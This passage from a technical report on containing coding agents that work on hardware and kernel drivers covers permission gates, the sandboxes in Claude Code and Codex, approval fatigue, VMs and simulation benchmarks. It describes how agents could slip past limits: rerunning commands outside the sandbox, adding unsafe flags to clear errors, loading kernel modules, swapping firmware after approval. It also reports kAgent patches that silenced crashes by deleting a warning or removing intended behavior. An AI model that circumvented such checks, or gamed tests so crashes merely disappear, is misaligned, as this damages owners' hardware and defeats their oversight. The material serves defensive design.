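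A real case could go undetected or unreported for several reasons. Owners may not notice the damage, or may blame an ageing part, as Nico did with his battery. Worn flash and overheated components can fail months after the agent has finished. Finding the cause of the dead network cards took more than two months, even with many victims and expert help. A single owner with a dead laptop has no other cases to compare it with. If the agent ran on that laptop, its logs may be on a disk the owner can no longer read. An owner who hopes for a free repair also has a reason not to mention the agent.

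## Permissions and limits enforced outside the model

Schlarp's prompt told Claude that it could interact with his devices "in non-mutating ways", but he describes nothing that would have stopped it from writing to them. The job required Claude to learn exactly how to overwrite each device's firmware. The prompt's instruction is the only safeguard he mentions for the night he left Claude alone with the unprotected capture stick.

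His account gives no sign that the agent disobeyed, but an instruction leaves the model to decide what counts as a change. The webcam, for example, has a command that switches it into a storage mode so that a computer can copy an update onto it. This changes nothing permanently, but it is the first step in replacing the firmware. The microphone accepts 48 commands, and an agent that tries an unfamiliar one cannot always know beforehand whether it will change something. In a long session, the harness could also drop the instruction when it shortens the conversation.

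Schlarp could have enforced the same limit with a small program, placed between the agent and the microphone, that passed on only the commands he had listed. The agent might still misjudge a command, but the program would block it if it wasn't on the list.

### One register write, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to make the fan on a test board quieter. The fan's speed depends on a register that takes values from 0 (stopped) to 255 (full speed), and the agent wants to write 40. It has no direct connection to the board, so it sends its request to a separate program, the gate. With invented limits, the request goes as follows:

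1. **Device.** The gate looks for the fan controller in a file the owner wrote. If the controller is missing from the file, the gate rejects the request without opening a connection.
2. **Action.** The file allows the agent to read several registers and write to this one.
3. **Value.** The file limits writes to between 100 and 255. The gate returns an error that gives this range, and the agent asks for 120 instead.
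4. **Approval.** The owner has decided that fan speeds within the range need no approval. For new firmware, the gate would show a person the device and the file, then wait.
5. **Write.** The gate saves the old value, writes 120 and reads the register back. It also starts a timer that returns the fan to automatic control.
6. **Log.** The gate records both requests, the refusal and the old and new values where the agent cannot edit them.

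The value check is the hardest to set up because it requires knowing which values are safe, and with undocumented hardware, often nobody knows. A reasonable starting point is to allow values that the vendor's driver was recorded writing and to require approval for any others.

A range check also covers only one write at a time. A fan speed of 120 may be fine while the board is idle but too slow during a long build. The gate can read the temperature itself and restore full fan speed when the board gets too hot.

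None of this works if the agent can reach the device another way. An agent with root access on the same machine could write to the register directly. It might do this simply because the gate returned an error and it searched for and found another command.

### Three systems compared

Agentic HIL is an open-source program that connects coding agents to circuit boards. It loads firmware onto a board, runs tests and returns the results. Agents use it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model extra tools. ZeroClaw and LoopHIL, both introduced earlier, also put limits between an agent and its hardware. The table compares what their developers document.

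| Step | Agentic HIL | ZeroClaw | LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Rejects undeclared devices before opening a driver | Reaches only listed device paths | Takes devices from a configuration the agent cannot change |
| Action | Owner grants or revokes individual permissions | Same security policy as the agent's other tools | Agent can use only the supplied tools |
| Value | Numeric ranges check test results, not writes | Warnings, no ranges | Limits on power, frequency and transmission time |
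| Human approval | Owner sets permissions in advance | Required for one firmware tool | None described |
| Log | Record designed to reveal tampering | None described for hardware | Tool calls, device actions and fingerprints of firmware files |
| Published measurements | None cited | None cited | One comparison by the developers |

Agentic HIL's permissions are the most detailed. Through MCP, an agent can reduce its permissions but never extend them. The program also refuses to load firmware while the owner allows raw debugger commands or a full erase of the chip, presumably because these would let an agent bypass the narrower limits. If the log is damaged, the test bench stays locked until a person intervenes.

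The owner changes permissions in Agentic HIL by running a command in an ordinary shell. An agent with an unrestricted shell in the same account could probably run it too, or operate the board with other software, so the agent's shell also needs a sandbox. When several computers share a bench, Agentic HIL does not check who sends it work, so its developers advise using a trusted network.

According to its manual, ZeroClaw requires a person to approve every use of `pico_flash`, a tool that writes firmware, and the owner cannot turn this requirement off. The manual does not state the same rule for `device_write_code`, which, judging by its name, also puts new code on a device. ZeroClaw agents can take requests through chat services such as Discord, and an owner can remove the hardware tools from all of these channels. The model's tool list then omits them, which is much safer than asking the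 model not to use them.

LoopHIL has the strictest value limits because its agents operate radio transmitters, which are regulated by law. Before a command reaches a device, LoopHIL calculates the power, frequency and share of time spent transmitting. If any of these is over the limit, the agent receives an error. The agent can write Python scripts to analyse its results, but they run without access to USB, serial ports or the network, so they can't bypass the checks.

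The calculation uses the settings that the agent's firmware declares, so firmware that declared one frequency and transmitted on another could pass. LoopHIL's spectrum analyzer might detect the difference, but only after the transmission had begun.

Of the three, only LoopHIL has published measurements of its limits. The simplest task required agents to transmit at 1 milliwatt. Shah and colleagues found that agents without LoopHIL transmitted at up to about 80 times that power (about 19 decibels too high). Every agent using LoopHIL transmitted at the right level.

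The LoopHIL paper attributes the improvement to the limit in the code, but LoopHIL also sets the transmitter's power for the agent, so part of the improvement may come from a tool that was already set up correctly. The experiment also didn't have agents try to defeat the limits. Agentic HIL's developers promise to treat any bypass as a security vulnerability, which is a good policy but doesn't show how likely a bypass is.

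### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Most owners will use the protections that come with their coding agent. These cover files, network connections and commands, and they treat a hardware device much like any other file.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. When the owner turns it on, the operating system restricts each shell command and any program it starts. On Linux and macOS, commands can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the owner adds. They can read almost the whole disk, including files that contain passwords, unless the owner blocks this. They can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks each site against a list of allowed sites that starts empty.

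A serial port or sensor bus appears on Linux as a file outside the project directory, so a sandboxed command should be unable to write to it. Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside the sandbox with the owner's full access. An owner can therefore keep the agent's shell inside the sandbox while a hardware gate such as Agentic HIL operates the board from outside. Only the gate's own limits then protect the board, because the sandbox does not restrict the gate.

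By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, instead of stopping. The agent can also, by default, ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, this second attempt runs without anyone's approval. Owners can change both settings, and anyone relying on the sandbox for hardware work should do so.

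According to OpenAI, Codex has one setting for what commands can reach and another for when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default and that, on the user's own computer, the sandbox typically limits the agent to the current project. Owners can make exceptions with rules that allow commands, forbid them or require approval for them, based on the words they begin with. OpenAI also offers a "full access" setting, with no sandbox and no approval prompts. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox.

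Rules that match command names are weaker than a sandbox, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to any program running inside it, whatever the program is called. A rule that forbids a particular firmware-writing program, for example, does not stop a Python script from sending the same data to the same chip.

### Why driver work defeats the sandbox

The kernel enforces these sandboxes. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, the kernel decides whether to allow it. A kernel module runs inside the kernel with the same powers, so it can change that decision, read any file or switch the sandbox off. A program that can write to raw memory can do the same by changing the kernel's data.

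All of this can happen without the agent intending it, because the sandbox around the shell does not constrain a kernel module that overwrites memory by mistake. The tracing tool that ruined network cards in 2008 was part of the kernel, so no restriction on files or commands would have prevented the damage.

In practice the conflict appears earlier, because a sandboxed command cannot load a kernel module, as Vaughan warned about Codex. In Claude Code, the owner can list commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that these have the owner's full access. It also warns against listing a command that runs a file from the project directory, because the agent can edit the file first. Loading a driver that the agent has just written carries the same risk, but the driver runs with kernel privileges.

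Claude Code will not start as root on Linux or macOS when the owner has set it to skip all permission prompts. The owner can easily get around this by starting it from an ordinary account that can use `sudo` without a password. A container does not fully isolate the agent either, because it normally shares the host's kernel. For kernel-level separation, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

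Linux can refuse kernel modules that lack a valid digital signature. If the signing key is on another computer, a person can review each module before the agent loads it. Manual review is practical for an occasional driver update but not for dozens of attempts in a night, and a reviewer may still miss a bad memory address.

For many hardware experiments, such as reading a sensor or adjusting a fan, the agent can call a small program instead of loading a new kernel module. The program runs as root, does only those jobs and belongs to an account the agent doesn't control. The sandbox stays intact because none of the agent's own code runs in the kernel.

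### When people stop reading the prompts

Approval prompts let a person examine each risky command, but people soon stop reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

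An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

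Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers rejected only six that it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People would probably be more careful with a laptop they had paid for. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that the number of prompts matters, whatever the starting level.

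Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Both kinds of review are likely to perform worse on hardware commands. The testers saw commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, but a command that sets a chip's supply to a harmful voltage may differ from the correct one by a single digit. Anthropic improved its classifier by giving it facts about the project, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier would need similar facts about the board to judge a voltage, and nobody has published a test of this.

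### Overnight runs without approvals

An unanswered permission prompt can delay an overnight run as much as a hung machine, so many people switch approvals off. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. That figure covers all kinds of work, and there is no separate count for overnight runs or work on hardware. OpenAI also complains that agents must stop every few minutes to ask for network access.

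Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts, by 84 per cent in Claude Code's case, according to an Anthropic figure reported by InfoQ (2026). But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxes take work to maintain, since each new capability needs its own configuration. Hardware work needs a lot of this configuration, which makes it especially tempting to switch off all the protections.

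Automated review is a compromise. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several of its paid plans in August 2026, and companies already use it for agents that run overnight. Codex has a similar option in which a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI says this changes only who reviews a request and does not expand what the first agent can reach by itself.

An automated reviewer still lets some dangerous actions through, and the classifier in the experiment above missed 11 per cent of them. It can also stop the work, because Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The sandbox is still off by default, so a new Claude Code session may have a classifier reviewing its commands but no fixed limit on what an approved command can do.

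### Which actions need a person

The best way to reduce prompts is to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo. Docker's agent software already sorts ordinary commands this way. In its example, the agent can read files freely but must ask before publishing code, and some commands are blocked completely. For hardware, a workable division is:

| Action | Examples | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|---|
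| Reading | Logs, device lists, registers known to be safe to read | Runs without approval |
| Reversible writing | Fan speed within a range, volume below a cap, a new kernel for one start | The gate checks limits, saves the old value and restores it if something fails |
| Writing that may cause lasting harm or remove the means of recovery | Firmware, voltages, the default bootloader entry | A person or a separate controller |

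Some register reads have side effects, so the first row should cover only registers that an existing driver already reads. The ThinkPad probe is a harder case. Its developers believed that the command could not change a memory chip, so they would have put it in the first row, and a permission system would have let it run.

The bootloader is in the last row, even though a rescue disk can usually repair it, because a bad default entry can end a night's work and disable the spare kernel meant for recovery. The gate can safely offer the narrower action of selecting a new kernel for the next start only.

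The agent can carry out actions from the first two rows overnight and queue the rest. In the morning, its owner might find one request to write firmware, with the file, the reason and the test results. People seem to give such requests more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

The owner should approve a particular file, not just the command that writes it. Otherwise the agent could rebuild the firmware after the approval and write a version that nobody has checked. The gate can prevent this by calculating the file's fingerprint when the owner approves it and again just before writing, and refusing to write if the two differ. It should also limit the number of firmware writes, since each one carries a small risk and these risks add up.

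When the rule is simple, a separate controller can enforce it instead of a person. A second computer could hold the only control connection to the board's power supply and accept only requests for 1.75 to 1.85 volts. A bench power supply with a knob that limits current does a similar job without software. The agent can't change either limit, even with full control of the board.

Once an on-device agent loads its own kernel modules, the gate on that machine can no longer enforce the division, because the modules can access the same registers without going through it. Only limits outside the kernel's control still work. On many older Chromebooks, for example, a screw on the main board keeps part of the firmware chip read-only until someone removes the screw. Most laptops have nothing as convenient, so their owners may have to do driver experiments on another machine or in a virtual one.

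## Virtual machines, device passthrough and simulated hardware

A kernel in a virtual machine can crash without stopping the agent that is testing it. The virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel and share of memory. The agent's harness stays on the real computer, the host, so even an agent on a single laptop becomes a tethered agent during the test.

A virtual machine normally has simulated hardware, so a driver for a particular Wi-Fi card has nothing to operate there. The computer's owner can give the virtual machine direct access to the real card (passthrough) or use software that imitates the card. The two options leave different things at risk and miss different faults.

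| Substitute | Protects | Still at risk | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kernel in a virtual machine | Host's kernel and files | Little, if the guest cannot write to the host's disk | Anything involving a device the guest lacks |
| Real device passed to a virtual machine | Host's kernel, memory and files | The device, including its firmware | Faults after sleep or a cold start, and faults in the computer's own firmware tables |
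| Simulated device | The host and the physical device | Little | Anything the simulation gets wrong or leaves out |

### Booting a new kernel with virtme-ng

Virtme-ng is an open-source tool that boots a new kernel in a copy of the running system. The Linux Foundation's slides *virtme-ng* (2024) describe it as a Python script built on QEMU, which imitates a computer's hardware, and KVM, the part of Linux that lets a virtual machine's code run directly on the real processor.

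Using virtme-ng takes two commands. In a directory of kernel source code, `vng --build` writes a minimal configuration and compiles the kernel, which takes minutes rather than hours according to the documentation. Then `vng` boots the kernel and opens a shell in the guest. The guest has the host's programs and files because it uses a copy-on-write snapshot of the host's disk. It reads from the real disk but writes to a separate layer, so an agent could delete every file in the guest without deleting any on the host. The new kernel's version name ends in "-virtme", so the agent can easily check which kernel produced a result.

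The snapshot prevents changes, but the guest can still read any data available to the account that started it, including documents and keys. If the agent turned on networking, the guest could send that data elsewhere.

Some virtme-ng options also weaken the protection. *VNG(1)*, the virtme-ng manual, warns that `--rw`, which lets the guest write to its root file system, can be dangerous for the host's files. `--force` may discard uncommitted changes in the source code. An agent might add either option to get past an error. An owner can prevent this by giving the agent a small script that accepts only the safe options and that the agent cannot edit.

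Virtme-ng includes an MCP server, so agents can use it as a tool. A terminal recording on asciinema shows the agent opencode testing a set of patches from the kernel mailing list. The agent built the kernel on another computer, booted it in a virtual machine on a laptop and ran the tests for sched_ext, a feature that lets programs decide which task the processor runs next. The tests found no new faults. Task scheduling is well suited to testing in a virtual machine because it needs no special hardware.

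Another recording on asciinema shows an agent doing a bisection, which finds the change that introduced a fault by repeatedly testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one. Searching 1,000 changes takes about ten builds, and on a physical machine the agent would have to reboot for each one.

### kGym and kAgent

The most extensive tests of agents on kernel crashes use virtual machines. *KGym* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the platform behind the Columbia crash-repair agent described earlier. The platform's crashes come from syzkaller, a program that crashes the kernel by sending it unusual sequences of requests. For each crash, syzkaller saves a short program, called a reproducer, that triggers the crash again.

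To test a patch, kGym compiles the patched kernel, boots it in a virtual machine and runs the reproducer. If the kernel does not crash within 10 minutes, the patch counts as a fix. Some crashes depend on timing, so kGym can run the reproducer in several virtual machines at once.

Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *kAgent*, then built an agent around kGym++, an improved version of the platform. A record of every function the kernel called before a crash can run to thousands of entries, so the agent first cuts it to about a dozen. It writes several explanations of the crash, each with a repair plan, and scores them against the shortened record, the crash report and the source code. It then writes patches for the best explanations, and kGym++ rejects any that do not compile within two or three seconds. The agent picks the patch that best fits its explanation, and kGym++ builds the patched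 kernel and runs the reproducer. If the kernel crashes again, kAgent uses the result in its next attempt.

kGym++ cut a build from 19 minutes to under three by recompiling only the changed files. Mathai and colleagues ran more than 500,000 building and patching experiments this way, which would hardly be practical on machines that someone had to restart by hand.

kAgent stopped 65 per cent of the 279 crashes in the test set when it knew which file to repair, and 54.5 per cent when it had to choose the files from the crash report. Much of this success seems to come from the loop. On 117 of the simpler crashes, an older Gemini model stopped 10 when it only wrote ten patches for each, and about 58 as part of kAgent. A newer Gemini model in the same loop stopped about 77.

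These figures count patches that stopped a crash, whether or not they repaired the bug. Mathai and colleagues compared 79 successful patches with the kernel developers' own fixes. They found that 26 were equivalent and another 12 addressed the right cause imperfectly. The remaining 41, just over half, stopped the crash but changed or removed intended kernel behavior. In one case the fault was a kernel warning, and kAgent deleted the line that issued it.

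This sort of false repair is especially easy with drivers, because a driver that fails to start its device will never crash while operating it. If the guest has no such device, the test gives the same result for that driver as for a good one.

Newer agents stop more crashes. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested three general-purpose agents on 534 kernel bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The agents stopped 74 per cent of the crashes on the first attempt, but only about 20 per cent of their patches closely matched the developers' fixes. Some of the others may still be good fixes, because a bug can be fixed in more than one way and the model that judged the patches required the same structure and logic. Agents matched the developers up to 25 per cent more often on bugs fixed before the models' training data ended, so the models may have memorised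 some of the fixes.

Each agent in this study worked in a container and sent its patches to a remote platform. The platform reported that the crash was gone, that it had happened again, or that the code did not compile. Access to these results raised the share of crashes stopped, by 29 per cent according to the paper's abstract and by 25 per cent according to its introduction.

For the final verdict, the platform ran the reproducer 25 times on each patched kernel. If all 25 runs finish without a crash, the formula for clean starts given earlier puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the remaining crash rate at about 11 per cent. This bound applies only to that reproducer.

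A virtual machine can still test some driver code. For example, kAgent repaired the Linux driver for Wacom drawing tablets, which made an invalid calculation when it received a packet length of zero. The reproducer triggered the fault in software, and kernel developers discussing the same bug agreed with kAgent's diagnosis. The test showed that the driver no longer crashed on a length of zero, but checking that the pen still draws would require a tablet.

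### Passing a real device to the guest

Many devices read and write the computer's memory without involving the processor. A network card, for example, stores each incoming packet at an address its driver has chosen. If the driver supplies the wrong address, the card may overwrite part of the kernel. The processor's memory protection cannot prevent this because the processor is not doing the writing.

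The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory, checks each device's reads and writes. For each device, it has a table that maps the addresses the device may use to physical memory. When the host passes a device to a guest, it fills in the table so that the device can reach only the guest's memory. The guest cannot edit the table, which is in the host's memory.

Suppose the guest has 2 GB of memory and its driver tells a network card where to put a packet. There are three possibilities:

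- The address is correct, say at 1 GB. The IOMMU finds it in the table and sends the packet to the right part of the guest's memory.
- The address is wrong and outside the guest, say at 5 GB. The table has no entry for it, so the IOMMU blocks the write. The host normally logs the device and the address, which gives the agent a good clue.
- The address is wrong but inside the guest, say at 1.5 GB, where the guest's kernel keeps its code. The IOMMU allows the write, and the guest probably crashes.

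Even then, the crash stays in the guest, because the guest's kernel controls only the virtual processors and memory the host has given it. The agent can reset the guest and try again, as in the Surface project.

Passthrough takes some work to set up. In virtme-ng's instructions for an NVIDIA graphics card, the user first stops the host's own driver from loading, which requires a reboot, and then assigns the card to VFIO, the part of Linux that hands devices to guests. The example assigns both the card's graphics processor and its audio output. Devices that can reach each other without going through the IOMMU form a group, and the host has to give up the whole group. A laptop with only one graphics processor would also lose its screen.

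The host is not completely safe from the device either. On some computers, a serious error on the PCI bus stops the whole machine. A device may also fail to reset when the guest stops and remain unusable until the host is restarted, as happened with Trifonov's graphics cards.

All of these protections are meant for accidents. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports tests from 2026 in which ordinary virtual machines did not reliably contain an agent skilled at cyberattacks.

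### Why passthrough does not protect the device

The IOMMU limits what a device can do to memory, but it doesn't restrict the commands a guest sends to the device. Passthrough is meant to let the guest's driver send those commands to the device's registers. If the device accepts firmware updates through those registers, the guest can overwrite its firmware just as a driver on the host could. The guest can also change a card's fan speed or voltage if the card lets software control them.

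Deleting the guest does not undo the damage, and when the host takes the card back, it gets the altered firmware as well.

The network cards that failed in 2008 would probably have failed in a guest too, since a guest can access the registers of any card passed through to it and the IOMMU does not block that access.

A write lock on the firmware still helps, if the device has one. The host can also intercept the guest's register writes instead of passing them straight to the device. The hypervisors used to record Apple's drivers work this way. The host could then refuse any write that starts a firmware update, as the gate described earlier does, but intercepting writes slows the device down.

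Passthrough also hides some faults. Putting a guest to sleep does not normally cut the power to the card, so the agent learns little about whether the driver restores the card's settings after a real sleep. Restarting the guest normally leaves the card powered too, so it is not a cold start. The guest has its own firmware tables instead of the laptop's, so a fault like the one in Pokhilko's laptop might never appear. Some parts of a laptop, such as the circuits that control its power, generally have to stay with the host.

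### Simulated boards

A simulated device puts no physical hardware at risk. It also lets an agent change the temperature or press a button by typing a command, which a real board on a desk does not.

*EmbedGym*, published in November 2026, tested how much this helps. It emulates four microcontrollers instruction by instruction, so an agent can run the same compiled firmware it would load onto a board. The emulated chips connect to 41 simulated components, such as sensors and displays, and to simulated Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. A circuit simulator calculates the voltages between them. The agent uses three commands: `set` changes a physical quantity such as light or temperature, `do` performs an action such as pressing a button, and `read` returns the state of the hardware.

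One task involved a sensor that measures both ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent's firmware set the wrong bit, so the sensor never switched to ultraviolet and its ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor would also report zero indoors, so the output looked correct. The agent found the mistake when it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero.

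Eight models attempted 598 tasks with three levels of access:

| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the firmware | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs and inspect components | 89.1% |

Running the firmware and reading its output barely raised the pass rate compared with compiling alone, as 7.1 per cent of the tasks changed from failing to passing but 6.1 per cent from passing to failing. EmbedGym suggests that output from sensors at rest misled the agents into changing correct code. Some of the changes in both directions could also be due to chance, since the agents started each task afresh at each level.

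Control over the inputs helped most with analogue sensors. Agents with this control fixed 83 per cent of the tasks they had failed with the compiler alone, compared with 29 per cent with text output. It helped least with network tasks, where the messages from the other device already contained useful information.

In 43.1 per cent of the remaining failures, the agent missed a bug that was visible in simulator output it had already received. In another 34.9 per cent, the agent had tried only normal inputs and not the one that caused the failure.

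### Simulated machinery

The closed-loop benchmark that García-Carrasco and colleagues published in October 2026 simulates the machinery that a chip controls. The firmware runs on an emulated ESP32 microcontroller, and a second program calculates how a tank, a heated chamber or a pressure vessel responds to the firmware's commands.

In the chamber task, for example, the firmware has to turn the heater on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C. It also has to keep the temperature under 56 °C, which means anticipating the rise, because the chamber keeps warming for a while after the heater goes off. Firmware that follows the thresholds correctly can still overheat the chamber, but in a simulation the overheating damages nothing.

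In the main condition, the agent wrote and ran its own tests, then submitted its solution once to a hidden set of tests. Each of the seven models attempted each of the five tasks three times. gpt-5.4 passed 14 of its 15 runs. Qwen3.5-27B, which ran on a single graphics card, came second with 9, and gpt-5.4-mini came third with 8. The smallest model passed none. In this condition, only gpt-5.4 passed the hardest task, a filtering sequence that has to recover from disturbances.

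The ability to test made little visible difference to gpt-5.4, which passed 13 of 15 runs when it had to submit without testing. Detailed explanations of each hidden-test failure helped some weaker models far more. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for instance, went from 4 passes to 10. With only 15 runs per condition, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

### Virtual devices generated from drivers

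EmbedGym's simulated components are based on datasheets and established driver libraries. Many PCI cards have no public datasheet but do have a Linux driver. *Bridging Kernel Drivers and Virtual Device Models with LLM-Powered Automation* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes DevGen, a tool that uses a language model to write a virtual device for QEMU from the driver's source code. DevGen compiles and runs the virtual device, then gives any errors back to the model to correct, along with examples of how similar errors were fixed before.

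DevGen produced usable devices for 44 of 50 PCI drivers from Linux 6.18. Syzkaller could test significantly more of the driver's code when connected to about a quarter of these devices. The tests triggered seven previously unknown crashes, one of which received an official vulnerability number.

A virtual device generated from a driver's code is useful for finding crashes in the driver, but it is weak evidence that the driver operates the real card correctly. If the driver writes to the wrong register, DevGen's model may create a device that expects the write there, and the driver will pass despite the error. An agent that is changing a working driver can partly avoid this by generating the device from the old version and running the new version on it.

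### Does success in simulation predict success on a board?

*EmbedGym* compares its simulation results with physical boards, using one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks. Of the 60 programs, 59 behaved on the boards as they had in simulation, including all 30 that had passed.

The exception was a program for an electronic compass that read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to the datasheet, the sensor does not update its readings until software has read all three, so the heading froze in simulation. The faulty program worked on the physical board because the board had a compatible copy of the sensor that did not wait for all three reads. The program should have failed on a board with the genuine sensor, as it did in simulation.

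This is good evidence for simple boards with documented components. Thirty successes without a failure are still consistent with up to about 9.5 per cent of passing programs failing on a board. The developers had also checked reference programs on physical boards while building the tasks, so they could correct the simulator where it was wrong. An undocumented laptop component has no datasheet on which to base a simulator, and agreement between the simulator and the hardware could be much worse.

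García-Carrasco and colleagues did not measure how their results carry over to physical boards. They list several things that only real hardware can fully reveal, including communication delays, watchdog resets and odd behaviour at power-up. They propose hardware-in-the-loop tests next, then carefully controlled studies on real devices. The number of crashes and the amount of code tested do not measure how closely DevGen's virtual devices match the physical cards.

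### One driver change in three stages

Suppose an agent is trying to make a network card lose fewer packets when many arrive at once. The driver gives the card a list of 256 memory buffers for incoming packets, and the agent increases the number to 512. The card and its faults are invented, but faults like these are common.

The agent starts with a simulated card generated from the old driver. In a virtual machine, it loads and unloads the new driver hundreds of times, sends packets of every size and makes the card return errors. The kernel's memory checks show that the driver still releases only 256 buffers when it unloads, and the agent fixes this. These tests can expose crashes and memory errors, but they can't show that the real card accepts 512 buffers, because the old driver never requested that many and the simulated card's response is a guess.

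Next, the agent saves a copy of a real card's configuration memory and passes the card to the guest. The card stops working after the first burst of packets, and the host's log lists blocked writes to addresses outside the guest's memory. The agent reads another system's driver and finds that lists longer than 256 entries need an extra setting. Without it, the card was misreading the list and treating other data as addresses. After the agent adds the setting, an hour of heavy traffic arrives intact.

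The passthrough test shows that this card, with this firmware, accepts the longer list. It also shows that the card did not try to write outside the guest during that hour, because the IOMMU would have blocked the attempt. The card could still have written to the wrong place inside the guest without anyone noticing.

The agent then moves to a spare laptop of the same model, with nothing valuable on its disk, and sets the new kernel to boot only once. The network works until the laptop sleeps and wakes, because the card loses the extra setting when its power is cut and the driver restores only the old settings. The passthrough test could not have revealed this, because the card had power throughout.

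After correcting the driver, the agent repeats the earlier stages. It then tests the driver on the spare laptop through sleep, cold starts and long periods of heavy traffic. These tests can rule out faults that appear often on that laptop in those conditions, but not rare faults or faults that occur only with another revision of the card.

Testing in this order also reduces the risk to the hardware. Suppose the agent writes 100 versions of the driver, the simulator eliminates 80 and passthrough eliminates 15 more. If each version has a 0.1 per cent chance of permanently damaging a card, running all 100 on one card carries a 9.5 per cent risk. The card used for passthrough runs only 20 versions, a risk of 2 per cent, and the card in the spare laptop runs five, a risk of 0.5 per cent. Most of the remaining risk is to the passthrough card, so that card should be a spare too.
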